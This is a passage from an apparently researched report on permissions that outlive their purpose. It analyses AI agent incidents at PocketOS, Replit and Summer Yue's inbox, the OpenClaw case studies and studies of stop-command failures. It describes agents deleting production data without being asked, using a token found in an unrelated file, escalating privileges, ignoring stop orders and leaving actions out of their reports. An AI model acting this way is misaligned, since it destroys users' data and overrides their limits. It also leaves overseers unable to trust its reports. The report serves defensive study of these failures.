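The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It met a "credential mismatch", apparently a login detail that the system would not accept. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which is much like a disk, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's software and data.

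To delete the volume, the agent needed a credential for Railway, and it found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains for PocketOS's services, but it also worked for every other operation. The agent sent Railway one command containing the token and the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

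The volume held the live data, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so PocketOS lost access to both. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

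In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the command and the token but disagrees about whether Crane could have chosen a token with less access. Crane wrote that Railway offered no scoped tokens and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment, and that this token had the widest scope available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

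Both are partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, but apparently not what it can do there, so a token for managing the live service's domains might still have been able to delete that service's data. A narrower token would have protected PocketOS only if it had excluded the environment the volume belonged to.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have prevented the damage. Customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API and to the deletion of backups.

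### Errors in later reports

Many accounts of the PocketOS deletion give the wrong date. Crane's post places it on a Friday afternoon and mentions 23 April as the day before, which makes it 24 April. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also uses that date. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists it under 27 April.

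The more serious error is about whether the data was permanently lost. The OECD's entry lists "significant data loss", and an early news story, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), called the destruction irretrievable. That was a fair reading of Crane's post, but Railway then recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery in a post dated 27 April, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces, adding that it was "apparently in full". Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS has all its data again, and says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. The post doesn't specify whether Railway recovered the data from the backups or the off-site copies.

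The OECD also mentions a 30-hour outage. The figure seems to come from Crane's post, but there it refers to how long Railway had gone without saying whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored the three-month-old backup, and its customers were working again with large gaps in their records.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied with a list of the rules it had broken, which Crane presented as a written confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and should have asked first.

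Parts of the confession can be confirmed from other records. The conversation and the commands show that nobody requested a deletion, and the project's rules are available to read. But nothing else supports the claim about the guess. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, using the text in front of it, which includes the commands, the rules and the user's demand for an answer. It can produce a plausible story whether or not that story matches what led to the command.

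Futurism judged Crane's account not wholly reliable because it relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* notes how obsequious the underlying models are. An agent that tends to agree with its user will probably also agree that it behaved terribly.

An agent can be wrong about its own actions. After an earlier deletion, at Replit, the agent wrongly told the user that the database could not be restored, according to technology24foryou's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article. Users also influence an agent's tone. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* notes that the Replit user even asked the agent for a grovelling apology letter.

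*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent blamed its own "carelessness". These statements are evidence of what the agents wrote when users confronted them, but not of why they deleted the files.

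### Had the PocketOS token lapsed?

Crane created PocketOS's token to manage domains, Railway accepted it, and the agent used it. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether PocketOS had finished managing domains by 24 April. A company that runs web services usually needs to change its domains from time to time, so the reason for the token probably still held.

Managing domains never justified deleting a volume, so the token's permission to delete volumes never had a valid reason that could end. The agent could have done the same damage on the day Crane created the token, just as the contractor could have opened the payroll on the first day with a key that was too broad.

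A better argument for a lapse is that the token's reason ends with each domain change, as with Santos-Grueiro's single-step capabilities, because nobody needs the token until the next change. If Crane had deleted it after every change, the agent would have had nothing to find. But by this standard almost every stored password would count as lapsed most of the time, and the term would no longer distinguish Klue's abandoned trial from a key that someone uses every Tuesday.

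PocketOS therefore only partly fits the pattern of a permission used after its reason has ended. It is mainly a case of a token used for something other than its purpose, and by an agent it wasn't meant for. When critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). That makes the incident a little like a theft in week one of the migration, except that PocketOS had put the agent to work where it could read the file.

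### How agents respond to ordinary errors

The PocketOS deletion began with a minor error, and an experiment suggests that agents often react to such errors by going beyond their task. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the term "accidental meltdown" for unsafe or harmful behaviour that follows a harmless error when no attacker is involved. It cites Crane's post among anecdotes suggesting that this happens in everyday use.

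They gave agents simple tasks in an isolated test environment and made something go wrong in one of seven ways. Four of the errors were on the computer itself:

- The file that the user asked for did not exist.
- A program needed a piece of software that did not exist.
- The agent lacked permission to read a file it had to summarise.
- The user asked for a protected file that only an administrator could open.

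The other three errors occurred on the web: a page was missing, a page loaded without the details the user wanted, and a site refused a request because it had received too many requests. For comparison, Jha and colleagues also ran each task without the error.

The main experiment used four agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's Magentic-One, with eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A smaller pilot tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. Another language model checked the record of each run for 13 unsafe behaviours, such as searching through unrelated files, contacting strangers and getting around access controls, and rated the severity of each as low, medium or high. Experts who reviewed a sample of 260 behaviours agreed with 96.5 percent of the grading model's labels and 89.2 percent of its severity ratings.

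| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs with an error in which the agent did something of medium or high severity | 1,297 of 2,000 (64.9%) |
| Successful runs without an error in which it did so | 1 of 406 (0.25%) |
| Medium- and high-severity behaviours that the agent reported to the user | 51.1% |
| Those it carried out successfully but left out of its final report | 41.0% |

The comparison in the first two rows is the strongest part of the study. The same kinds of agents on the same kinds of tasks almost never misbehaved when everything worked. The last two rows give another reason to distrust what agents write about their own conduct.

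The two permission errors most resemble the PocketOS case. In the test with the unreadable file, the agent could run any command with administrator rights without entering a password, though the user hadn't mentioned this. With GPT-5 as the model, Jha and colleagues counted 22 instances of agents raising their own privileges in 72 runs of this test, and 44 in 72 runs with the protected file. In one run, an agent that could not open a file searched the computer until it found a log showing that it had administrator rights. It used them to print the system's settings, which contained both the secret from the file and the researchers' own OpenAI key. As at PocketOS, the agent found access that nobody had pointed it to and used it to get past an obstacle.

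Five of the 13 behaviours became steadily more common across newer and larger OpenAI models, and letting the models think for longer did not make meltdowns rarer. Jha and colleagues caution that they had few runs for any model other than GPT-5. Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with meltdowns were longer still. Stopping an agent after a set number of steps would prevent some meltdowns, but a preliminary analysis found it would also prevent a lot of useful work.

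The 64.9 percent figure is easy to misread as the chance of a disaster like the one at PocketOS. In the main set of runs with GPT-5, 120 of each framework's 228 runs with errors involved the missing web page. The most common behaviour in those runs was "web reconnaissance", such as probing a site for other addresses where the file might be. A site's owner could reasonably object to that, but it is far less serious than deleting a company's database. The three coding agents also had full access to the files and the shell. Jha and colleagues argue that many people run them this way, but users who restrict that access might see lower rates.

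None of the 2,000 runs tests for a lapsed permission, because the user's task was still open in every one by design. In the pilot with Claude Code, an agent blocked from part of the network found a way around the block and saved the instructions in its project memory, where later agents could read them. Its final answer mentioned the workaround but not the saved instructions. Nobody had granted the agent that access, so this isn't a lapsed permission either, but the workaround could outlast the task that prompted it.

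### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform where people build applications by describing them to an AI agent. The agent deleted the application's live database, which had records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports, based on Lemkin's posts, that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the live system.

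As at PocketOS, the first reports made the loss look permanent. The agent told Lemkin that it had "destroyed all database versions", but the platform's rollback feature could still restore the data. The agent also wrote that it had panicked when the database returned empty results. Many articles repeated this as the cause, though, like the PocketOS confession, it is the agent's own account.

Replit's agent still had write access during the code freeze, which was apparently only a request to the model. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, all but confirmed that users had no way to enforce a freeze. flyingpenguin's *Failure to RTFM Leads to Viral Integrity Vibe Breach by Replit* quotes him as saying that the company had heard the "'code freeze' pain loud and clear" and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code.

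This is the clearest case of lapsed permission among these incidents. Lemkin gave the agent access so that it could build the application, which required changing the database. He then withdrew his consent to changes, but the platform still accepted the agent's commands, and the agent used its access to delete the data.

On the available evidence, Replit is a full case if a temporary withdrawal of consent counts. Lemkin presumably meant to let the agent make changes again later, so one could describe the permission as suspended rather than ended. That difference seems small for a deletion made during the freeze, when he had forbidden changes. The timing of the freeze also calls for caution because it rests on Lemkin's posts. Masad's comment supports the general complaint that the agent ignored freezes, but not the details of this one.

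### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, even though she had told it to ask first. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory, scheduled tasks and messaging apps. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks. According to 3DTested, the agent was already archiving old email in other accounts when she added her personal inbox.

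Yue told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to", according to the programmer Simon Willison, who quotes her instruction. The agent started deleting anyway. Her screenshots show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. The agent continued to run commands, one with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

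Yue's explanation is *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the framework replaces the older parts with a summary. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. She is a good witness because she had access to the screen and the conversation, but CoClaw points out that no independent evidence confirms the cause.

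Compaction is also only a partial explanation. It could account for the loss of the first instruction, but Yue sent the stop messages after the deletions had begun, and the agent carried on. The framework may not have passed her messages to the model until the running commands had finished, though no source establishes this. The failure of a stop command to reach work already under way is a separate weakness of agent frameworks.

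The sources also disagree on how much the agent deleted. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete emails". Some headlines say it wiped the whole inbox, but an inbox large enough to trigger compaction would probably have held far more than 200 emails.

Before 6:01, Yue had allowed the agent to look and make suggestions, but to delete only once she agreed. She had set that limit from the start, so the early deletions were outside what she had allowed. They are almost the reverse of using a lapsed permission, because the agent acted before its permission to delete had begun. From 6:01, Yue was withdrawing her consent altogether, and anything the agent deleted after that fits the definition. Nobody has reported how many emails it deleted after her first stop message, so the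 case is only a partial example, and it is better evidence of an agent losing a limit it had been given.

By Yue's account, the agent lost her "not yet" instruction partway through the task but kept its access to her email. Saved approvals can cause the opposite problem by remaining in effect after their task ends.

### Requests that became permanent processes

In the same month, researchers deliberately tried to make OpenClaw agents run forever, in one of many case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The person making the requests was not the agents' owner. The study gave several agents their own email accounts, storage and unrestricted use of a shell, and connected them to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

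In the first attempt, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped. In the second, the researcher asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and said the setup was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash said they would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left both scripts running.

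The third attempt ended on its own after about six minutes. In the last attempt, the researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and always add a question. They continued for about an hour on 8 February, then turned off the scheduled tasks that drove the exchange. Flux also created a cron job, a task the computer repeats on a schedule, to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

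Many summaries give a much longer duration for that conversation. In the version of 23 February, Shapira and colleagues reported that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. In the later web version, they changed this to one hour, which is the figure to cite, and reported that the agents stopped without help.

The first two attempts differed in whether the request included an end. The agent stopped when it reached the condition "until nothing has changed", but the request to monitor a file had no end, and the agent did not supply one or ask for one. Similarly, when given an everyday instruction to check email and respond when appropriate, the agent kept replying to messages it had already answered until the researchers restricted it to unread ones. These are single examples, not a measured rate, but they suggest that a request's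 wording can determine whether the work ever stops.

Of all the agent cases, the scripts look most like a permission that outlives its reason, because a brief chat exchange left something running on the owner's server. The evidence is limited, however, so this is only a partial case. The owner had given Ash its shell access, but the request for the scripts came from someone with no authority over the server, so it is unclear whether anyone had properly authorised them. The researcher's interest in the file presumably ended with the test, but Shapira and colleagues don't say when the scripts were stopped or how long they ran afterwards. Flux's cron job may have done little at first, because scheduled tasks often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February.

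The setup also limits how far the result applies. OpenClaw advises against giving outsiders direct access to an agent's chat channels, and the researchers deliberately ignored this advice. If an owner followed it, the agent could still answer the owner's own careless request with an endless script, but it would not do so for a stranger.

### Why the third question decides these cases

In all four incidents the agent had access that worked, and it used that access. They differ in whether the reason had ended first.

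| Case | Reason for the access | Had it ended before the use? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Managing web domains | Unknown, but probably not | Partial; off-purpose use |
| Replit | Building an application | Yes, if a temporary freeze counts | Full, on that condition |
| Yue's inbox | Suggesting what to delete, then deleting with approval | Not at first; yes after the stop messages | Partial; lost limit |
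| *Agents of Chaos* scripts | Watching a file during a test | Probably, but no source gives a time | Partial |

These distinctions matter for choosing a remedy. An expiry date on Crane's token would have helped only if it had fallen before 24 April, while a narrower scope or a 48-hour delay could have saved the data on any day. In the Replit case, a narrower scope set at the start would have been little use, because the agent needed to change the database until the freeze began. Lemkin needed a switch to remove write access at that moment.

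Revoking all access would also have been more disruptive here than at Klue, which no longer needed its trial token. Lemkin and Yue still wanted their agents to do part of the job, so revocation would have stopped useful work as well as harmful work.

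## Revocation that misses copies and work under way

Lemkin and Yue tried to stop their agents but had no reliable way to do it. Sometimes the grantor can revoke access and does, but the access or its effects continue anyway. Suppose the company in the migration example deletes the contractor's key at the end of week two. The administrator may have forgotten a second key made for testing. The contractor may have used the first key to create an account for a colleague, and the database still accepts that account. Or the contractor may have scheduled a nightly job to copy the tables, which keeps running because it no longer needs the key.

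In all three situations someone tried to revoke the access, whereas at Klue nobody tried to revoke the trial token. The attempt makes the failure harder to notice, because a grantor who has deleted a key and seen a confirmation has little reason to check again.

### Credentials missed in a clean-up

In October 2023, an intruder broke into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare noticed the attack on 18 October. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues wrote in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that a prompt response had contained it.

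After such a theft, companies usually *rotate* the exposed credentials, which means replacing each one and making the old one stop working. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, report that Cloudflare meant to rotate all of them but missed four:

- a token for a service called Moveworks, which gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian server, where it kept its internal wiki and bug database
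- an account for another service, Smartsheet, with administrator rights over the bug database
- an account with access to the company's source code
- an account for a separate cloud environment that held no customer data.

Cloudflare left these four credentials in place because it wrongly believed they were unused. TechTarget noted that it was unclear why Cloudflare believed this. Lack of use is also a strange reason to keep a credential, since unused credentials are the safest to delete.

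The intruder began testing the credentials on 14 November and got into the Atlassian server the next day with the Moveworks token and the Smartsheet account. Over the following week, the intruder opened 36 of about 2 million bug tickets, 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 120 of 11,904 code repositories. Some of the tickets were about replacing secrets and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. The intruder also copied 76 repositories onto the Atlassian server. Cloudflare could not tell whether they had then been copied out of its systems, so it treated them as stolen.

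By the time Cloudflare found the intruder, deactivating the missed credentials was no longer enough. The intruder had used the Smartsheet account on 16 November to create a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and had installed a remote-control program on 22 November. An alarm went off at 16:00 on 23 November. Cloudflare deactivated the Smartsheet account 35 minutes later, and found and deactivated the new account 48 minutes after that. The intruder was last active the following morning, shortly before Cloudflare removed the program.

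Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined 4,893 systems, which occupied much of its technical staff until 5 January. CrowdStrike's separate investigation supports Cloudflare's account of what the intruder did, but the explanation for the four missed credentials is Cloudflare's own.

If Smartsheet still needed access in November, the reason for giving it an account had not ended. But Cloudflare no longer had a reason to accept the secret that a thief had copied, and it had set out to stop accepting every credential leaked at Okta. If that decision counts as withdrawing consent to the old secrets, the incident fully fits the subject of this report. Otherwise, it is a theft of credentials that were still valid, which Cloudflare had a month's warning to revoke.

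A similar clean-up failed in March 2026 at Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws. Attackers had taken a privileged token from Trivy's automated systems in late February, and the Trivy team rotated its credentials on 1 March. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and that the attackers kept some access through still-valid credentials. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a related tool to code that steals credentials. The team contained this within about three hours. The attackers returned on 22 March and published two more malicious versions and some of Aqua's internal code.

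OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, suggests another way the attackers could have kept their access. The team did not revoke all the credentials at the same time, so the attackers could have used one that still worked to read the replacements. They may then have attacked with current credentials, which would make this an ordinary theft. If they used old credentials that the team had missed, it resembles the Cloudflare case. Neither account establishes which credentials they used, so Trivy is a partial case.

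### Permissions derived from the revoked one

A complete list of credentials would have helped Cloudflare, but it is not always obvious which permissions should end together. Even OAuth does not fully settle this. Because of refresh tokens, one user approval may have produced several working tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how an application notifies the server that a token is no longer needed.

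When an application asks a server to revoke a token, the server has to invalidate it immediately, although Lodderstedt and colleagues accept that the change may reach some machines later than others. If the application names a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same approval, provided it supports revoking access tokens, which the standard recommends but does not require. If the application names an access token, the server can choose whether to revoke the refresh token too. If the refresh token stays valid, it can be used to get a new access token.

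Some access tokens are also self-contained, so the site receiving one can check it without contacting the server that issued it. The site receives no notice of a revocation unless it has an extra connection to that server, and Lodderstedt and colleagues define no standard method for this. In the photo-printing example, the printing service might therefore still be able to fetch photos until its last access token expired. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes a single request that would make a server revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login.

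An OAuth server can look up which tokens came from the same approval, but revocation is harder when people and agents pass permissions on to one another. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export. Before the export runs, the organisation revokes its grant to the agent's manager. Whether the export should still run depends on where the agent's permission came from. In the two diagrams below, each arrow is a grant.

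| | Before the revocation | After it | Should the export run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | organisation → manager → agent | manager → agent, with no route from the organisation | No |
| Case B | organisation → manager → agent, and organisation → agent | organisation → agent | Yes |

Before the revocation, the two cases are identical in who has access and who can pass it to whom. In both, the organisation can give permission to the manager and the agent, and the manager can give it to the agent. A system that stored only these facts would have to give the same answer about the export in both cases, and one of those answers would be wrong.

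Choi and colleagues prove that the number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Imagine an organisation at the top of a chain of N people or agents, each of whom grants the permission to the next. Permission can already flow from anyone to everyone further down, so an extra grant that skips a step changes nobody's access today. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants, and each may or may not exist, so the number of different structures with the same current permissions is

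2^(N(N − 1)/2)

For any of these extra grants, some series of revocations leaves the recipient with access only if that grant exists. A system that must always decide access correctly therefore has to record every extra grant. With N = 2, there is one possible extra grant, and the two structures are cases A and B. With N = 10, there are 45 possible extra grants and about 35 trillion structures.

The 45 yes-or-no facts fit in six bytes, but a list of current permissions does not include them, and nobody can work them out from the list later. Allowing each person only one grantor would shrink the record, but it would also rule out case B, and a legitimate export would fail whenever the manager left.

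The answer for case A also depends on the policy that a grant ends when the person who made it loses the authority to make it. Organisations often want the opposite. For example, a purchase order usually stays valid after the manager who signed it leaves. Choi and colleagues also consider a rule under which the manager's grant to the agent stays on record and takes effect again if the manager regains access. Under that rule, a company that rehired a manager after two years would revive every permission the manager had passed on that nobody had separately revoked, probably including some whose reasons had ended.

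### What language models remember about grants

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could answer such questions. They invented pairs of histories that had the same current permissions, later revocation and question, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both correctly.

| Model | Information it received | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
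| Four open-weight models | A short extract of the events | 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 |
| The same four | The extract and a trusted system's current decision | 16, 16, 16 and 15 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 | A short extract of the events | 0 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 | The full history | 30 of 32 |

The extracts were limited to 256 tokens. GPT-5.6 scored zero because it lacked information, not because it reasoned poorly, as the two extracts in each of its pairs were identical. The open-weight models' high scores are also less impressive than they look, because the trusted system had supplied the answer. In practice, a framework that shortens a long history, as Yue's did, can drop the one grant that a later decision depends on.

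In another test, two of the open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, kept their own notes as events arrived, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma 61. With an exact record of the grants, which always fitted within the same limit, they answered 94 and 88 correctly. The models had enough room for the facts but did not maintain them reliably. Adequate notes did not guarantee correct answers either. In tests involving expiry dates, Gemma's notes passed Choi and colleagues' checks for 30 of 32 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

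Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of 128 trials. All eight went through when a check outside the model was only advisory, and none did when the software enforced it. The enforced check did not improve Qwen's judgement, and it depended on an accurate record of the permissions granted.

### What a stopped agent can leave behind

Even when a system keeps an accurate record of grants, revoking one does not recall messages already sent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a remote worker program that serves two separate grants. Under one of them, an agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider, such as a hold on a payment card. The program in charge then shuts the agent down by cancelling its task and revoking its token, and it receives confirmation that the task was cancelled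 and the agent's process has exited. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the remote worker can still act on it and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

Each of the three signals is true, but none of them covers the queue:

| Signal | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The process has exited | One program has stopped running | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs, queued messages and other credentials |
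| The server has confirmed the cancellation | The server has received the request and perhaps tried to act on it | The work itself, its subtasks and messages already sent |
| The server has revoked the token | The server no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it, and work that other systems have already accepted |

Shutting down the remote worker would prevent the transaction, but it would also stop legitimate work under grant B. Zhu and Wang would let a piece of work continue only if grant B independently justified it and the system recorded the switch from grant A to grant B. Otherwise, work that should have ended with grant A could continue under grant B.

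The main protocols for agents give no stronger guarantees than those in the table. MCP, the standard that Cursor uses to connect its agent to tools, handles long-running work through an extension called Tasks, part of a revision that Model Context Protocol (2026) scheduled for 28 July 2026. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server that receives a cancellation request must acknowledge it but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still be listed as working afterwards, and may finish normally. The program that sent the request may delete its own records of the task immediately and need not check again, so it might never learn that the work was completed.

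Cancellation can also fail in A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents. According to pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation for one A2A library, the server will try to cancel a task but may fail because the task has already finished or does not support cancellation. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its A2A service, tells developers to expect no more updates on a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation, but a lack of updates doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

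A protocol can't reasonably guarantee cancellation, because many services can't provide it. For example, a server cannot undo a payment that has already gone through. But a user may wrongly take "cancelled" to mean that nothing more will happen.

Zhu and Wang propose two steps that together give a stronger guarantee. A *cut* prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under the old grant. A *fence* at each place where an action takes effect then rejects further attempts under that grant. The system must also account for every action accepted before the fence and every message still in transit. If an outside service offers no way to check or block its remaining work, the system reports the result as indeterminate, no matter how long it has waited.

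They tested a small implementation with 17 cases. The most informative ones gave the same kind of late action different treatment:

| What the system did | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Made the cut but added no fence | 1 of 1 |
| Made the cut and added the fence | 0 of 2 |
| Did both, then restarted or faced a process with outdated information | 0 of 2 |

All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang predicted. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records they deliberately falsified. These results show that the program follows its design and that the fence, not the cancellation, stopped the late actions. The tests ran on one local system with harmless stand-ins for actions and no outside providers, so they don't show whether real services could supply the fences.

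### Stop commands in six agent frameworks

Widely used software has some of the same gaps. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested what happens in six open-source agent frameworks when a user pauses, resumes or cancels a run, or when a time limit passes. Each test ran a very small program with no language model and one action, which wrote a line to a log when it took effect, so Khan could see whether the action came before or after the stop. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure and repeated every test in at least three separate environments.

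| Framework | Did another action run during an approval pause? | Did an action run twice after a resume? | Did an action take effect after cancellation? | Did an action take effect after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
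| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such pause | No result | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes, and it delayed the timeout message |

A worker thread runs a tool separately from the main program, which often has no safe way to interrupt it. In the five Python frameworks, the user saw that the run had been cancelled, but the tool's action still took effect afterwards. Three of these frameworks cancelled cleanly when Khan wrote the same tool as asynchronous code, which regularly gives the main program a chance to stop it. LangGraph.js did not, because the JavaScript system it runs on cannot interrupt asynchronous code. Whether "cancel" works may therefore depend on how a developer wrote the tool, which users cannot see.

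Repeated actions have a different cause. Both versions of LangGraph resume a paused step by rerunning it from the beginning. If the step charges a customer's card and then asks for approval to send a receipt, approving the receipt charges the card again. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour. LlamaIndex and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid repeating actions by saving completed work.

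Some frameworks handle timeouts better. LlamaIndex passed the test, and OpenAI's framework does not let developers set a timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside, which makes their results less directly comparable.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that companies use to keep long processes going through crashes. Temporal did not repeat completed actions, but actions could still take effect after a timeout. Cancellation worked if the tool regularly reported back to Temporal, because Temporal delivers the cancellation in its reply. A tool that never reported back kept running after the cancellation. Temporal documents these limits, so developers can at least plan for them.

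Khan considers the approval pause the most serious problem. If a step contains both a request for approval and a separate action, the frameworks pause the request but let the action run. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as the pause ran, and none of the 694 scheduled after it did. Khan then had four language models propose actions on three tasks chosen because they tended to produce this arrangement. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more ordinary customer-service tasks, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time, so the problem is probably rarer in everyday use.

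### When late actions use a lapsed permission

When software acts during an approval pause, the user has not yet agreed to anything, so the software is not using a lapsed permission. The same was true when Yue's agent deleted the first emails. A repeated charge is closer to the 1,001st share at Knight Capital, because the customer owed one payment and the second charge exceeds what the permission covered.

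Cancellation and timeouts fit the definition better. The user withdraws consent or the time limit ends it, and the framework still lets the tool act. A tool whose payment request has already reached the bank used its permission before it ended, but if the tool is still preparing the request, it has not used its permission yet and the software could still refuse. Khan, like Zhu and Wang, puts the dividing line at about the point where the system can no longer prevent the action. Khan's log recorded actions that crossed this line after the user had seen the cancellation, so by this standard the tests demonstrate the use of lapsed permissions, though only with harmless log entries.

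Khan estimates that a failed cancellation usually lets through only the one action already in progress, so the likely damage is limited. Yue's agent kept issuing commands for minutes after she first told it to stop, which one unfinished action would not explain unless it was a long one. Khan did not test OpenClaw, the framework Yue was using.

Khan also built SoundGate, a separate program that must approve each action immediately before it happens. It blocks late, repeated and rejected actions, and it prevented every failure that Khan had measured in the six frameworks. In the 1,200 runs with language models, it reduced actions during a pause from 215 to zero. However, a tool that a developer forgets to connect to SoundGate can act without approval, unless the operating system blocks that tool's other routes to the outside.

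Khan searched the frameworks' public bug reports for these problems and found 13 direct reports, dated from March 2025 to May 2026, from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six described repeated work, five described faulty handling of parallel approvals, and two described failed cancellation. The count is a poor guide to how often the failures happen, because nobody knows how many runs went well and most users never file a report. None of the five approval reports describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding, although a user might not notice if it did.

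The two cancellation reports are the closest to real cases of lapsed permission. In one, part of a LangGraph workflow did not stop when it was cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to the end after its user cancelled it or it timed out. Khan does not say what either workflow did in the extra time, so both are partial cases.

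## Ways to make a permission end with its reason

Some remedies end a permission even if everyone has forgotten about it. Khan's cancellation tests start with someone pressing stop, but nobody at Klue tried to stop the trial token, so even a perfect cancel button would have made no difference there.

A computer can't look up whether a migration has finished unless someone has recorded it. These remedies therefore have it check something easier: an end date, a sign that the grantor is still running, recent use, a message about a change, or the end of one step in the task. Any of these substitutes can leave a permission in place after its reason has ended, or remove it while the holder still needs it.

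### A fixed lifetime

Website certificates will soon test short lifetimes on a large scale. Certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules in a voluntary body, the CA/Browser Forum. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers voted for it, five abstained and none opposed it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it.

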